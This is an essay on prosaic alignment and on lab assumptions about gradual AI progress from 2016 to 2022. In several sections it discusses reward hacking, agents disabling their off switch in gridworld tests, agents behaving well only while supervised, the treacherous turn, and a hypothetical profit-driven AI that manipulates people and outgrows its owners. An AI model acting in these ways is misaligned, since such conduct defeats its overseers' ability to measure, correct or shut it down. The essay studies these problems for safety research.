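# Prosaic alignment and the assumption of gradual progress in the safety strategies of frontier AI labs, 2016 to 2022

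## The two assumptions and how to tell them apart

Prosaic alignment is AI safety research that tries to make very capable AI systems do what people want, starting from existing machine-learning methods rather than waiting for a new theory of how intelligence works. Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2016. Over the next six years it shaped the safety work of OpenAI (founded in 2015), DeepMind (founded in 2010 and owned by Google since 2014) and Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit, worked on the dangers of superhuman AI before any of these companies existed and has been one of their most persistent critics.

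Prosaic alignment research assumes that future systems will resemble present ones. The labs' plans usually also assumed that these systems would arrive in steps small enough for a lab to learn from each before taking the next. Whether the labs argued that progress would be gradual or simply assumed it depends on what "gradual" means, and people in the field still disagree about that. In 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described a move from a "discontinuous" to a "continuous" view of progress, and MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) called the messaging confusing and asked what the word meant.

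Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people want it to do. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's fullest account of its safety plans, uses a different threshold: a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In a note for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo describes takeoff as AI's transition from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence.

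The resemblance assumption is that people will build transformative AI with techniques much like current deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. The continuity assumption is that general AI capability will rise without large sudden jumps, so each system will be a modest step beyond the last.

### Four ways it could go

Resemblance concerns what kind of machine advanced AI will be, and continuity concerns how large the steps toward it will be. Each could be true or false regardless of the other, and the value of today's safety research differs in each of the four cases.

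| Case | What it might look like | What today's safety research is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar techniques, gradual arrival | Each year's neural networks do somewhat more than last year's. Engineers find a flaw in one model and fix it in the next. | Most of it keeps its value, and every new system tests it again. |
| Familiar techniques, sudden arrival | A lab trains a larger network of the usual kind. The network crosses some threshold and can now carry out long, difficult projects in almost every field. | The methods still fit the machine, but they have to work the first time. Tests on weaker models may mislead. |
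| New techniques, gradual arrival | Researchers emulate an insect's brain in software, later a mouse's, later a human's. Many firms run emulations and none pulls far ahead. | Work specific to neural-network training is mostly lost. Researchers have time to start again on the new systems. |
| New techniques, sudden arrival | Most of the parts of a general intelligence already exist. One project finds the missing idea and soon has a system far beyond anyone else's. | Little of the technical work applies. General theory might, and so might agreements between governments and companies. |

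An example from the textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates the difference between the two familiar cases. When people find a way to "jailbreak" a language model, or get around its safeguards through prompting, the developer can fix the weakness in the next version. If takeoff were fast, the developer might have to fix every such weakness before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely afterwards. A sudden jump with familiar techniques would need some mechanism. The one Shah and colleagues take most seriously, though they think it unlikely, is a threshold effect in which reasoning reaches a level of coherence that unlocks many abilities at once.

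The economist Robin Hanson's scenario, brain emulation, is gradual in one respect and extremely quick in another. The survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* recounts that Hanson doubted that one project would outstrip the rest of the world, but thought machine intelligence could double the economy within months.

The idea that AI may be missing one final insight comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set the terms of much of this debate. If everything else is ready when that insight arrives, progress that looked hard suddenly becomes easy. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls this "grossly implausible", arguing that AI research had advanced slowly but steadily for sixty years and that human intelligence has too many parts for one insight to supply. This objection counts against the idea that one insight would be enough, but it does less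 to rule out a new technique that beats the old ones by a wide margin.

The table's last column describes how well research stays useful over time, but the ranking can reverse when we ask how much difference an extra year of research makes. In an essay published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord observed that early safety work is nearsighted because nobody yet knows what form AI will take, so specific work may not help. A slow takeoff would fix this by giving researchers a period in which they could see the threat clearly, and it might also bring in hundreds of times as much work from the rest of society. They concluded that technical researchers should concentrate on fast takeoff, where each contribution counts for more because so little other work would get done. They also thought that people choosing a broader strategy should push for a slow takeoff.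 A researcher who follows this advice works on fast takeoff while hoping for, and perhaps expecting, a slow one.

The two assumptions are logically independent, but evidence for one can still support the other. Shah and colleagues state and argue for them separately, but concede that a change of paradigm would also put continuity in doubt, since the record of smooth progress comes largely from the present paradigm. Evidence that deep learning will last is only weak evidence that it will advance by small steps, however, because a new training method within deep learning could still produce a jump.

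### Three things called continuity

People have used "continuity" to describe smooth change in at least three relations: how capability changes with inputs (chiefly computation, data and research effort), how capability changes over calendar time, and how effects on the world change with capability. Shah and colleagues rely only on the first and explicitly assume nothing about calendar time.

A small calculation shows how far these can come apart. Suppose that a test of general capability gains 10 points every time research effort doubles, at every level of effort. Capability is then as smooth against inputs as anyone could ask. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computers, so that better systems amount to more research effort. For this case Shah and colleagues adapt a standard model from growth economics:

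dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^γ

Here A is the efficiency of the AI systems, c is the stock of computers and θ is a constant. The exponent γ equals λ − β + 1, where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Research effort is c times A, so it doubles whenever A does. If γ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With γ = 2, and the constants set so that the first doubling takes four years, the model gives this:

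| Years from the start | Research effort | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 20 |
| 7 | 8 | 30 |
| 7.5 | 16 | 40 |
| 7.75 | 32 | 50 |
| 7.875 | 64 | 60 |

An observer who extrapolated from dates alone would see the score rise by 2.5 points a year over the first four years and forecast just under 20 points for the last date in the table, when the actual score is 60. The score rises by 30 points in the final ten and a half months, as much as in the previous seven years. An observer who tracked research effort would have predicted every score correctly.

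Setting γ = 2 makes for round numbers, but the evidence points to much less dramatic growth. The model produces runaway growth only if λ/β is greater than 1. For computer chess, where the data are best, Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Median estimates for several other kinds of software are above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The model also overestimates the speed of progress by leaving out the need to run experiments, and underestimates it by ignoring growth in computing.

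Even if capability rises smoothly with inputs, the steps between systems can be large. If a lab raised its inputs 64-fold between one system and the next, the new system would score 60 points higher on the same curve. A lab that hopes to learn from each system before the next therefore needs both a smooth curve and gradual increases in inputs, whether it limits them by choice or for lack of money. Shah and colleagues include this second condition when they refer to "relatively gradual increases in the inputs". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* records a related point from some critics of the word "continuous", that a curve can be mathematically continuous and still rise very steeply.

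Writers often confused discontinuous progress with progress that is fast but continuous, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* set out to separate the two. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* goes further and suggests that a smooth takeoff may well be quicker in calendar time than a discontinuous one, because useful systems exist earlier and can help build their successors.

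AI's effect on the world is also a separate quantity, and Christiano proposed to measure takeoff by it. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly three times the world economy's rate in its best modern years, so even this "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval. Kokotajlo checked estimates of past world output for cases where output doubled without first doubling over a complete interval four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, based on sparse data, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture.

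Steady progress in capability can have sudden effects. If a job has twenty steps and any error is fatal, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time, with independent errors, finishes the job about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time. Customers might ignore the first system and reorganise their business around the second. Conversely, slow adoption can spread the effects of a sudden advance over years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a related objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once one knows which quantity to plot, but not in practice.

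*Continuity Assumptions* offers one explanation for why these meanings get mixed up so easily. Beliefs about continuity along different dimensions need not go together, but in practice they correlate strongly. The essay suggests, as a guess, that these beliefs come more from how people do mathematics than from particular observations of the world. If that is right, one would expect many authors to hold a firm view on continuity and write down few reasons for it.

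### The picture the labs inherited

When the labs began to publish safety agendas, the best-known classification of takeoffs was Bostrom's. It sorts them by how long it takes to get from a machine at roughly human level to one that is radically superintelligent. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These terms were used loosely, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord count months as fast. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and let people test each slightly more powerful technology in turn.

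Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, sets out his model, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it). Effort would rise once human-level AI attracted money and attention, and would rise faster after a "crossover" point, past which the system did most of the work of improving itself. Difficulty might fall at the same time, for instance because a human-level machine could read the whole internet very quickly.

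One participant in the reading group asked why a machine would reach human level without first having read most of the internet. Later events supported the point behind the question, since developers trained language models on enormous amounts of web text long before those models approached human ability in general.

Bostrom's classes don't cover progress up to human level, which is where the labs relied most on their assumption of continuity. A person can, without contradiction, expect small steps up to human level and a fast takeoff after it.

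### Three questions for each document

These distinctions yield three questions for any research agenda, charter or release policy. Does the document state the assumption? Does it give reasons for the assumption? Would the plan fail without it?

"Progress will be gradual" could mean that any of the three relations is continuous, so the statement is of little use until readers know which one it refers to. A lab with good grounds for one of these claims may be relying on another.

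An author may argue that gradual progress is likely, or only that it is the case worth preparing for, because work on it is feasible or would matter most. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the second kind of argument about fast takeoff, recommending work on it without claiming that it is probable. It would be a mistake to read such an argument as a forecast or as evidence for one.

A plan needs an assumption if the plan would fail were the assumption false, regardless of which assumptions it states. One way to test this is to consider whether the plan would still work in the other rows of the table of cases. *Takes on takeoff* gives the example of methods in which AI systems supervise slightly smarter systems, which depend on there being no big jump in capability. Each supervisor has to understand enough of its successor's work to judge it, so a large enough jump would make supervision fail even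 if every system were an ordinary neural network. A method for inspecting the inner workings of neural networks might still work after the same jump, but it would be of little use if the next systems were not neural networks.

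## The 2016 Concrete Problems agenda

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed five research problems that they thought machine-learning researchers could start experimenting on immediately. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Amodei had moved to OpenAI by August, and he and Olah later helped found Anthropic.

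"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from a machine-learning system because its designers chose the wrong objective, took too little care over how it learned, or made some other error in building it. The definition excludes deliberate misuse, privacy and fairness, though its authors thought those topics urgent too. Most of the examples concern reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. The paper sorts accidents by where in the design process something goes wrong, and illustrates each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

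| What goes wrong | Problem | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| The designer chose the wrong objective | Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. |
| The designer chose the wrong objective | Reward hacking | It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision. |
| The objective is right but too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | It has to tell stray sweet wrappers from stray phones without asking the owner every time. |
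| The objective is right but the system behaves badly while learning, or has learned too little | Safe exploration | It tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet. |
| The objective is right but the system behaves badly while learning, or has learned too little | Distributional shift | It learned its methods in a factory and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office. |

A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room has no reason to steer round a vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything else the robot ought to leave alone. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment. The simplest version penalises any difference from the room's starting state, but a robot under that penalty would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. A designer could instead compare the room with how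 it would have looked had the robot done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. Penalising the robot's influence is also difficult, because empowerment, a standard measure of influence, counts a button that cuts power to a million homes as a single bit, since the agent can only press it or not press it.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores highly by meeting its objective as written while defeating the purpose. A robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might make new ones to clean. If a designer notices that clean offices use a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using it, the robot could pour bleach down the drain. The bleach case is an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure that normally tracks a goal stops tracking it once someone optimises the measure hard.

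*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* traces reward hacking to several general causes. An agent's sensors may show it only part of the world. A neural network that has learned to compute the reward may give absurdly high scores to odd inputs. A capable agent could tamper with the physical device that computes its reward. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that person. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates reward hacking to the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer who cannot fully observe a worker has to reward something measurable, and the worker may score well on that measure without doing the work.

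Scalable oversight is the problem of training an agent when judging its work properly takes too long to do for every training example. The best judge of whether a robot had cleaned an office well would be a user who spent a few hours inspecting it. Nobody has time to do that for every example, so the robot learns from signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user looks happy or whether any dirt is visible. One proposal in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was to show the agent its true reward on a small share of attempts and let it learn which of these signals predict the reward on the others. As a first experiment, the paper suggested simple control tasks with the reward visible in a random 10% of attempts. OpenAI and DeepMind later built research programmes around scalable oversight.

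An agent also learns by trying actions whose results it cannot foresee and may not be able to undo. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it comes too near the ground, because they know the few things that can go wrong. An agent that runs a power grid can fail in far more ways than anyone could write rules for. Distributional shift was already a practical problem in 2016. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reports first-hand experience of speech recognisers that were trained on clean recordings and failed on noisy ones, while remaining highly confident in their wrong transcriptions.

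### From the robot to powerful AI

Amodei and colleagues noted that public discussion of accidents had focused on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, and cited Bostrom's book as the example. They argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that the problems it described would matter for more powerful systems, citing three trends. Reinforcement learning, which ties an agent closely to its surroundings, was becoming more promising. Agents and environments were getting more complex, which gives agents more to damage and more loopholes to find. AI systems were also gaining autonomy. A speech recogniser that only makes suggestions can do little harm, while a system that controls an industrial process can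 do harm that people may be unable to correct.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not estimate how fast these trends will proceed. It expects the problems to become more important as capabilities advance, and describes empirical work on them as "robustly useful" against both short-term and long-term risks. It does not discuss takeoff, including how fast capability might rise, whether it might jump, or whether anyone would have time to correct a mistake in a very powerful system. The closest passage says that developers can often fix reward hacking in simple systems "as part of an iterative development process", but that it may become more severe with more complicated rewards and agents that act over longer periods. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), the post that announced the paper, calls the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for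 future systems".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses reinforcement learning and supervised learning "for concreteness" and says similar issues are likely in other kinds of AI. This claim does not extend to remedies designed for neural networks.

MIRI was more explicit in the same year. Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* is the written version of a talk on MIRI's new machine-learning agenda. Its premise is that future AGI will plausibly share many qualities with present-day machine learning, and its topic is how people could make such systems safe if so. That November, Christiano published his own argument for starting from present methods.

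The agenda is useful in the near term even if progress isn't gradual or later AI systems don't resemble current ones, because a robot that breaks vases is a problem either way. Its long-term value depends on whether its remedies still apply to later systems and whether researchers can learn about strong systems from experiments on weak ones.

### Amodei's "tactical" disagreement

Amodei explained his thinking that August in an interview with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute published as *Transcript* (Conn, 2016). He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. He did not rule out their extreme scenarios, which he thought would result if the paper's problems occurred in a system more powerful than people.

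Amodei called his difference with the people who worried about such scenarios "tactical". He preferred problems that researchers could work on empirically now. A researcher suspects that a system has some flaw, tests it, finds one part of the flaw and not another, and tries again. Science had gained a lot from this feedback loop, he said, and he hoped that work on present problems would help researchers understand the long-term ones.

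The paper's concreteness also won over people who had dismissed long-term worries. Amodei reported that Oren Etzioni, a vocal sceptic of long-term AI risk, had praised the authors for asking the right questions. Amodei attributed much of the earlier scepticism to vagueness about what anyone could work on.

This is a good argument about method wherever a failed test does little harm, but it gives no reason to expect the loop to keep working once the systems are powerful. For the loop to keep working, people must be able to survive each failure, and each system must be similar enough to the next for the lesson to carry over. Amodei presented the link to long-term safety as a hope.

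Steinhardt had raised the difficulty a year earlier. In his 2015 essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, he argued that AI deserves at least the engineering care given to bridges, and that machine learning did not yet meet that standard. For example, a program that identified names in text fell from 92% accuracy to 58% on a similar-looking dataset. He also thought, tentatively, that highly capable AI would need precautions beyond ordinary engineering. An AI that learns wrong facts will make wrong predictions and may notice, but it might never get evidence that it has learned the wrong values. And because an AI would presumably learn from experience and run much faster than people think, "its capabilities may change rapidly, ruling out the usual process of trial-and-error".

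That sentence describes exactly the conditions under which Amodei's loop would fail, and the 2016 paper contains nothing like it, although Steinhardt was one of its authors. He may not have changed his mind, since six people had to agree on the text and had chosen to leave extreme scenarios aside. He also did not treat rapid change as a reason to wait. His essay recommends starting five lines of research immediately, including ways for machines to learn values and ways to make their reasoning transparent. Still, at least one of the authors knew of a reason why trial and error might stop working, and the joint agenda did not address it.

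### Tests on a small board

DeepMind turned much of the list into tests the following year. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built nine environments covering eight safety problems, including side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift. They chose the problems with very powerful agents such as AGI in mind. Each environment is a grid of at most ten squares by ten, on which the agent moves one square at a time.

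The agent learns from a reward it can observe, and the experimenters judge it by a hidden performance function that captures what they want. In half of the eight problems the two differ, so the agent can earn a high reward while behaving in ways the experimenters don't want. In the other half they are identical, and the problems are hard for other reasons, such as a map that changes after training.

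One board is a garden where the agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered. Every plant has a 3% chance of drying out on each move, so the agent has to keep watering. One square holds a bucket, and an agent that puts it over its head sees every plant as watered. Another board is a warehouse where the way to the goal crosses a square that has a 50% chance of switching the agent off for the rest of the episode. An interrupted run scores about −100 points, and a completed run scores 50 minus the number of moves. The agent can therefore score higher by making a detour to a button that disables the off switch, although the designers want it to ignore the button.

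Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. They used 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C tends to be unstable. With some tuning, both agents learned to maximise the visible reward quite well. They did badly on the hidden function where it differed from the reward, and struggled to reach the best possible score where the two were the same.

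Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were bound to fail on the hidden function, because neither has any mechanism for working out what its designers meant beyond the reward. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that could, and are more useful as a minimum check. An algorithm that disables its off switch on a small board is unlikely to behave well in a power station, but one that passes may have learned nothing that applies beyond the board. The suite also omits scalable oversight, which the team found hard to express on a grid.

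### Reward hacking as agents grow more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) examined what happens to reward hacking as agents become more capable, which Steinhardt and his earlier co-authors had only predicted in the 2016 paper. They wrote nine faulty reward functions for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the faulty reward (the proxy), scored them on the true one, and varied the size of the neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude.

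| Task | Faulty rewards | True reward fell in larger networks | The fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All tasks | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In one of the traffic cases, the designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a self-driving car from a slip road onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to keep the car stopped on the slip road. For example, suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second on the highway, and a merging car would travel at 25 and slow the others to 28. The average speed of all 21 cars would be 27.9. If the car stops on the slip road instead, the average is 28.6, so the reward is higher even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

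Pan and colleagues call such a shift a phase transition. At some network size, the proxy reward rises sharply, the true reward drops sharply, and the agent starts behaving in a qualitatively different way. They found related effects when they increased agents' capabilities in other ways. With more training on Riverraid, both rewards rose at first, then the true reward fell. Finer control in the traffic task lowered the true reward while leaving the proxy roughly unchanged. Hacking occurred even though the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases. Larger networks did not always do worse on the true reward. When the researchers rewarded the Riverraid pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the actual game.

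Amodei and his co-authors had expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex, and the five cases in which stronger agents did worse partly support that prediction. The sudden drops weaken the feedback loop, because a developer who tested each traffic controller before training a larger one would have had little warning before the car stopped merging. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends cannot catch every case, and they proposed a monitoring task in which a detector uses a trusted agent of moderate ability to recognise when another agent has gone wrong.

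These experiments count against the inference that if capability rises gradually, the ways systems fail will also change gradually. They do not refute the continuity assumption, which concerns general capability. The failures happened in narrow simulations, under rewards that the researchers made faulty on purpose, and three of the four sudden drops come from one traffic simulator.

Developers could respond by restricting capability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists several works that discuss limiting how hard an AI system optimises, so that a faulty objective does less damage. This approach is hard to reconcile with a plan to build increasingly capable systems.

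Reward hacking also appeared in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model against a reward that a second model has learned from people's comparisons of outputs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that language models trained this way frequently exploit flaws in the learned reward, producing text that it scores very highly but human raters score badly. The 2016 paper had warned that learned rewards could be abnormally high for some inputs, though its examples then were robots and video games. The appearance of reward hacking in a rather different kind of system supports the paper's view that the problem has general causes. Remedies may not carry over in the same way, so each has to be tested separately.

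### The missing problem of deception

Deception is not among the five problems. *AI safety seems hard to measure*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, explains why it might matter more than most: dangerous AI systems may appear safer than they are, so it could be hard to know whether safety research was succeeding. Amodei's loop depends on a researcher seeing the failure. A researcher can find the dirt left by a robot that closes its eyes, but would record a success for a system that behaves well only while someone is testing it.

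Amodei and colleagues briefly discussed concealment. Their cleaning robot might hide from people who could tell it about new kinds of mess. They also proposed trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone and that would alert the operators if an agent exploited them. They conceded that a sufficiently capable agent could "see through" a trip wire and do less obvious harm instead. They also suggested that an agent that rarely sees its true reward would have reason to be open with people, because it relies on their everyday reactions to predict that reward. Hiding a mess under the rug would make those reactions misleading. The suggestion works only for an agent that is trying to earn the true reward.

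Leike and colleagues included a version of the missing problem in their 2017 suite. On one board, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is there half the time, and the agent can see when it is. The designers want the agent to take the longer route either way. Leike and colleagues compare the problem to diesel cars that detected emissions tests, and to Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it. The board captures much less than a treacherous turn, because the agent only has to learn one habit for each of two visible conditions, which requires no plan and no understanding of the supervisor.

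The most likely defence of the list in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is that it was limited to problems ready for experiments in 2016, when agents offered little realistic deception to study. Schulman and Steinhardt, who co-wrote that paper, helped revise the list when larger models arrived, working with Hendrycks and Carlini on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). The 2021 paper cited the challenges that recent large-scale models had introduced, and made monitoring, meaning the identification of hazards, one of its four main problems.

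Revising the list as systems reveal new failures applies the feedback loop to the agenda itself. This policy is reasonable if the first AI systems that try to deceive their makers do it badly enough to get caught, as one would expect if capability rises in small steps. After a large jump, the first attempt might succeed. The defence therefore depends on the continuity assumption, which Amodei did not argue for in the paper or the interview.

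## Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

Christiano coined the term "prosaic AI alignment" in a November 2016 essay, five months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. By the time of MIRI's *February 2017 newsletter* (2017), he was a researcher at OpenAI, where he later led the team working on language model alignment. Amodei wanted to work on present systems because researchers could test ideas on them, while Christiano wanted to mainly because he thought researchers would learn little about alignment by waiting for better systems.

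Prosaic AGI, as he defined it, can replicate human behaviour but involves no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People might build prosaic AGI. Christiano put the chance at more than 10%.
2. Developers would most likely train it by reinforcement learning, and nobody knows how to make reinforcement learning carry out human wishes instead of maximising some easily calculated reward.
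3. Developers could deliberately limit such systems, but this would only work for as long as nearly everyone did it.
4. Building prosaic AGI would not necessarily teach anyone how to align it.
5. Researchers can work on the problem now almost as well as they could with the finished AGI in front of them.
6. Prosaic AGI should therefore probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

The argument is conditional, so someone who thinks that AGI will probably require new ideas can still accept all six steps. Even a 10% chance of a disaster that nobody knows how to prevent is enough to justify the work. Christiano supported the 10% by pointing to the previous thirty years, in which learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well against methods that required an understanding of "how to think". He also guessed that someone forced in 1990 to describe a concrete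 way AGI might work could easily have given 10–20% to the same group of possibilities.

To illustrate the second step, Christiano imagined a company run by software trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. The company might make cheaper goods than its human competitors, but it might also manipulate people, practise extortion and influence government policy. Its shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled its computers and its reward signal. As the software improved, it could become more powerful than its owners or the police. A reader later objected that reward shapes how an agent thinks and need not become what the agent wants. Christiano agreed that training need not produce an agent that tries to get reward, but said this left open which rewards would produce the behaviour people want.

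The third step is about competition. If most developers agreed to use only limited systems, anyone who defected would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors with very powerful systems might quickly overtake everyone else. Christiano thought humanity could probably handle this, but that the chance of permanent failure was still unacceptable. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he estimated that the risk of failing to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

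The fourth step follows partly from the definition. If AGI arrives without new ideas about intelligence, its builders will have learned which designs work and how to train them, but they will have no new theory for aligning it. Christiano thought that having the AI might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem. In 2016 a programmer could already write code that might produce superhuman reinforcement learning, given enough computation and adjustment, while nobody could write comparable code for any of the main alignment proposals.

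This step is the weakest part of the argument if alignment depends on facts that researchers can discover only by examining capable systems. Amodei's loop of testing and correction depends on such facts, as do the labs' later plans to learn from each model they released. Christiano allowed for some useful experimental data but expected it to make less difference.

### How much would it help to know the details?

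For the fifth step, Christiano gave an upper limit on what researchers lose by starting early. Suppose they don't know which of several network designs developers will eventually use, and an alignment method made for one design is worthless for all the others. They can still work on the most likely design. If its probability is p, an hour of their work is worth, on average, p times as much as an hour by someone who knows which design will be used. Knowing the details in advance can therefore speed up research by a factor of at most 1/p, which is four if p is 0.25.

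A reader suggested that the relevant probability was that of the least likely design, because a research community would spread its effort. For example, four designs might have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, with researchers dividing their time in the same proportions. If the 10% design turned out to be right, only a tenth of their work would have been useful, and knowing in advance would have made them ten times as productive. Christiano replied that he meant the first extra unit of effort, which a researcher would put into the most likely design. In this example, knowing the right design in advance would make that unit 2.5 times as productive on average, though a researcher without that knowledge would still have a 60% chance of working on the wrong design.

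The limit of 1/p applies only if AGI is prosaic. If there is a 10% chance that it is, and the most likely design has a 25% chance if so, an hour's work is worth 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5%, of a fully informed hour. Knowing everything in advance could then make the work 40 times as valuable. This assumes that work on prosaic AGI is useless for any other kind, which Christiano thought unlikely. He argued that whatever AGI people built would probably use many of the same techniques and share the alignment problems that come with them.

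### Why an early arrival gets more weight

Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment research was perhaps ten times as important if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. He reasoned that the research had diminishing returns and that early arrival would leave less time for other people to do it.

If the chance of arrival within 15 years is 20%, the early case contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of expected value and the later case contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The early case therefore accounts for 2/2.8, or about 71%, of the total, although it is only a quarter as likely. In 2021 Christiano told Filan that he saw a 5–10% chance of AI greatly speeding up most human work within ten years and about a 25% chance within twenty, so 20% is fairly close to his later estimates.

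Prosaic AGI is also more likely if AGI arrives early, because there is less time to develop fundamentally new ideas. If AGI had a 50% chance of being prosaic if it arrived early and a 10% chance if it arrived late, the overall probability of prosaic AGI would be 18%. But prosaic AGI would account for about 39% of the expected value of alignment research, because most of that value lies in the early case. This is an argument about research priorities rather than a forecast, like Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to work on fast takeoff.

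The result depends heavily on the factor of ten, which Christiano supported only with a simple heuristic. If early work were only twice as valuable, the early case would account for a third of the total.

### Rapid progress as a reason to start

Christiano's argument does not require AGI to arrive gradually. He wrote that the situation would be especially risky if AI progress were surprisingly rapid. His other risk factors were a difficult alignment problem, political tension, fragmented development and a large "hardware overhang", meaning a stock of computers that new AI software could immediately use. All of these reduce the time or cooperation available for solving alignment after prosaic AGI arrives, so they strengthen the case for solving it beforehand.

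The 2016 essay therefore presents the resemblance assumption as a possibility, gives reasons to take it seriously, and does not rely on the continuity assumption. Christiano did argue for a slow takeoff in 2018, and iterated amplification, the training method he proposed, may need small steps between systems. Someone could reject both the slow takeoff argument and the method and still accept his reasons for working on prosaic AGI.

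### MIRI's doubts about feasibility

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They believed that the most likely way to build an aligned AI was to understand intelligence much more deeply first, and that reaching AGI without that understanding would be disastrous.

Nate Soares (2018) explained this view on MIRI's behalf in *2018 update our new research directions*. He agreed with much of Christiano's argument. Humanity did not need a coherent theory of intelligence to reach AGI, he wrote, since evolution had produced human intelligence without any understanding. But evolution selected for genetic fitness, and the people it produced use birth control and pursue things that only correlated with fitness, such as sweet food. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce its errors, might likewise produce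 a system whose internal goals differed from those its developers had trained it for. Soares thought that even major progress on the robustness of current systems would leave an AGI built on similar principles "too opaque to align in practice".

The two sides also disagreed about what would count as progress. MIRI's researchers wanted to remove confusion about basic concepts. A neural network trained to predict mathematical results, for example, may predict them well without anyone learning how a reasoner should handle uncertainty about mathematics. Christiano thought that good reasoning might be as messy as biology, and that safety researchers, a small minority of the field, could not expect to invent better AI than everyone else. He wanted a way to turn whatever capable technology others developed into an aligned system that was nearly as efficient.

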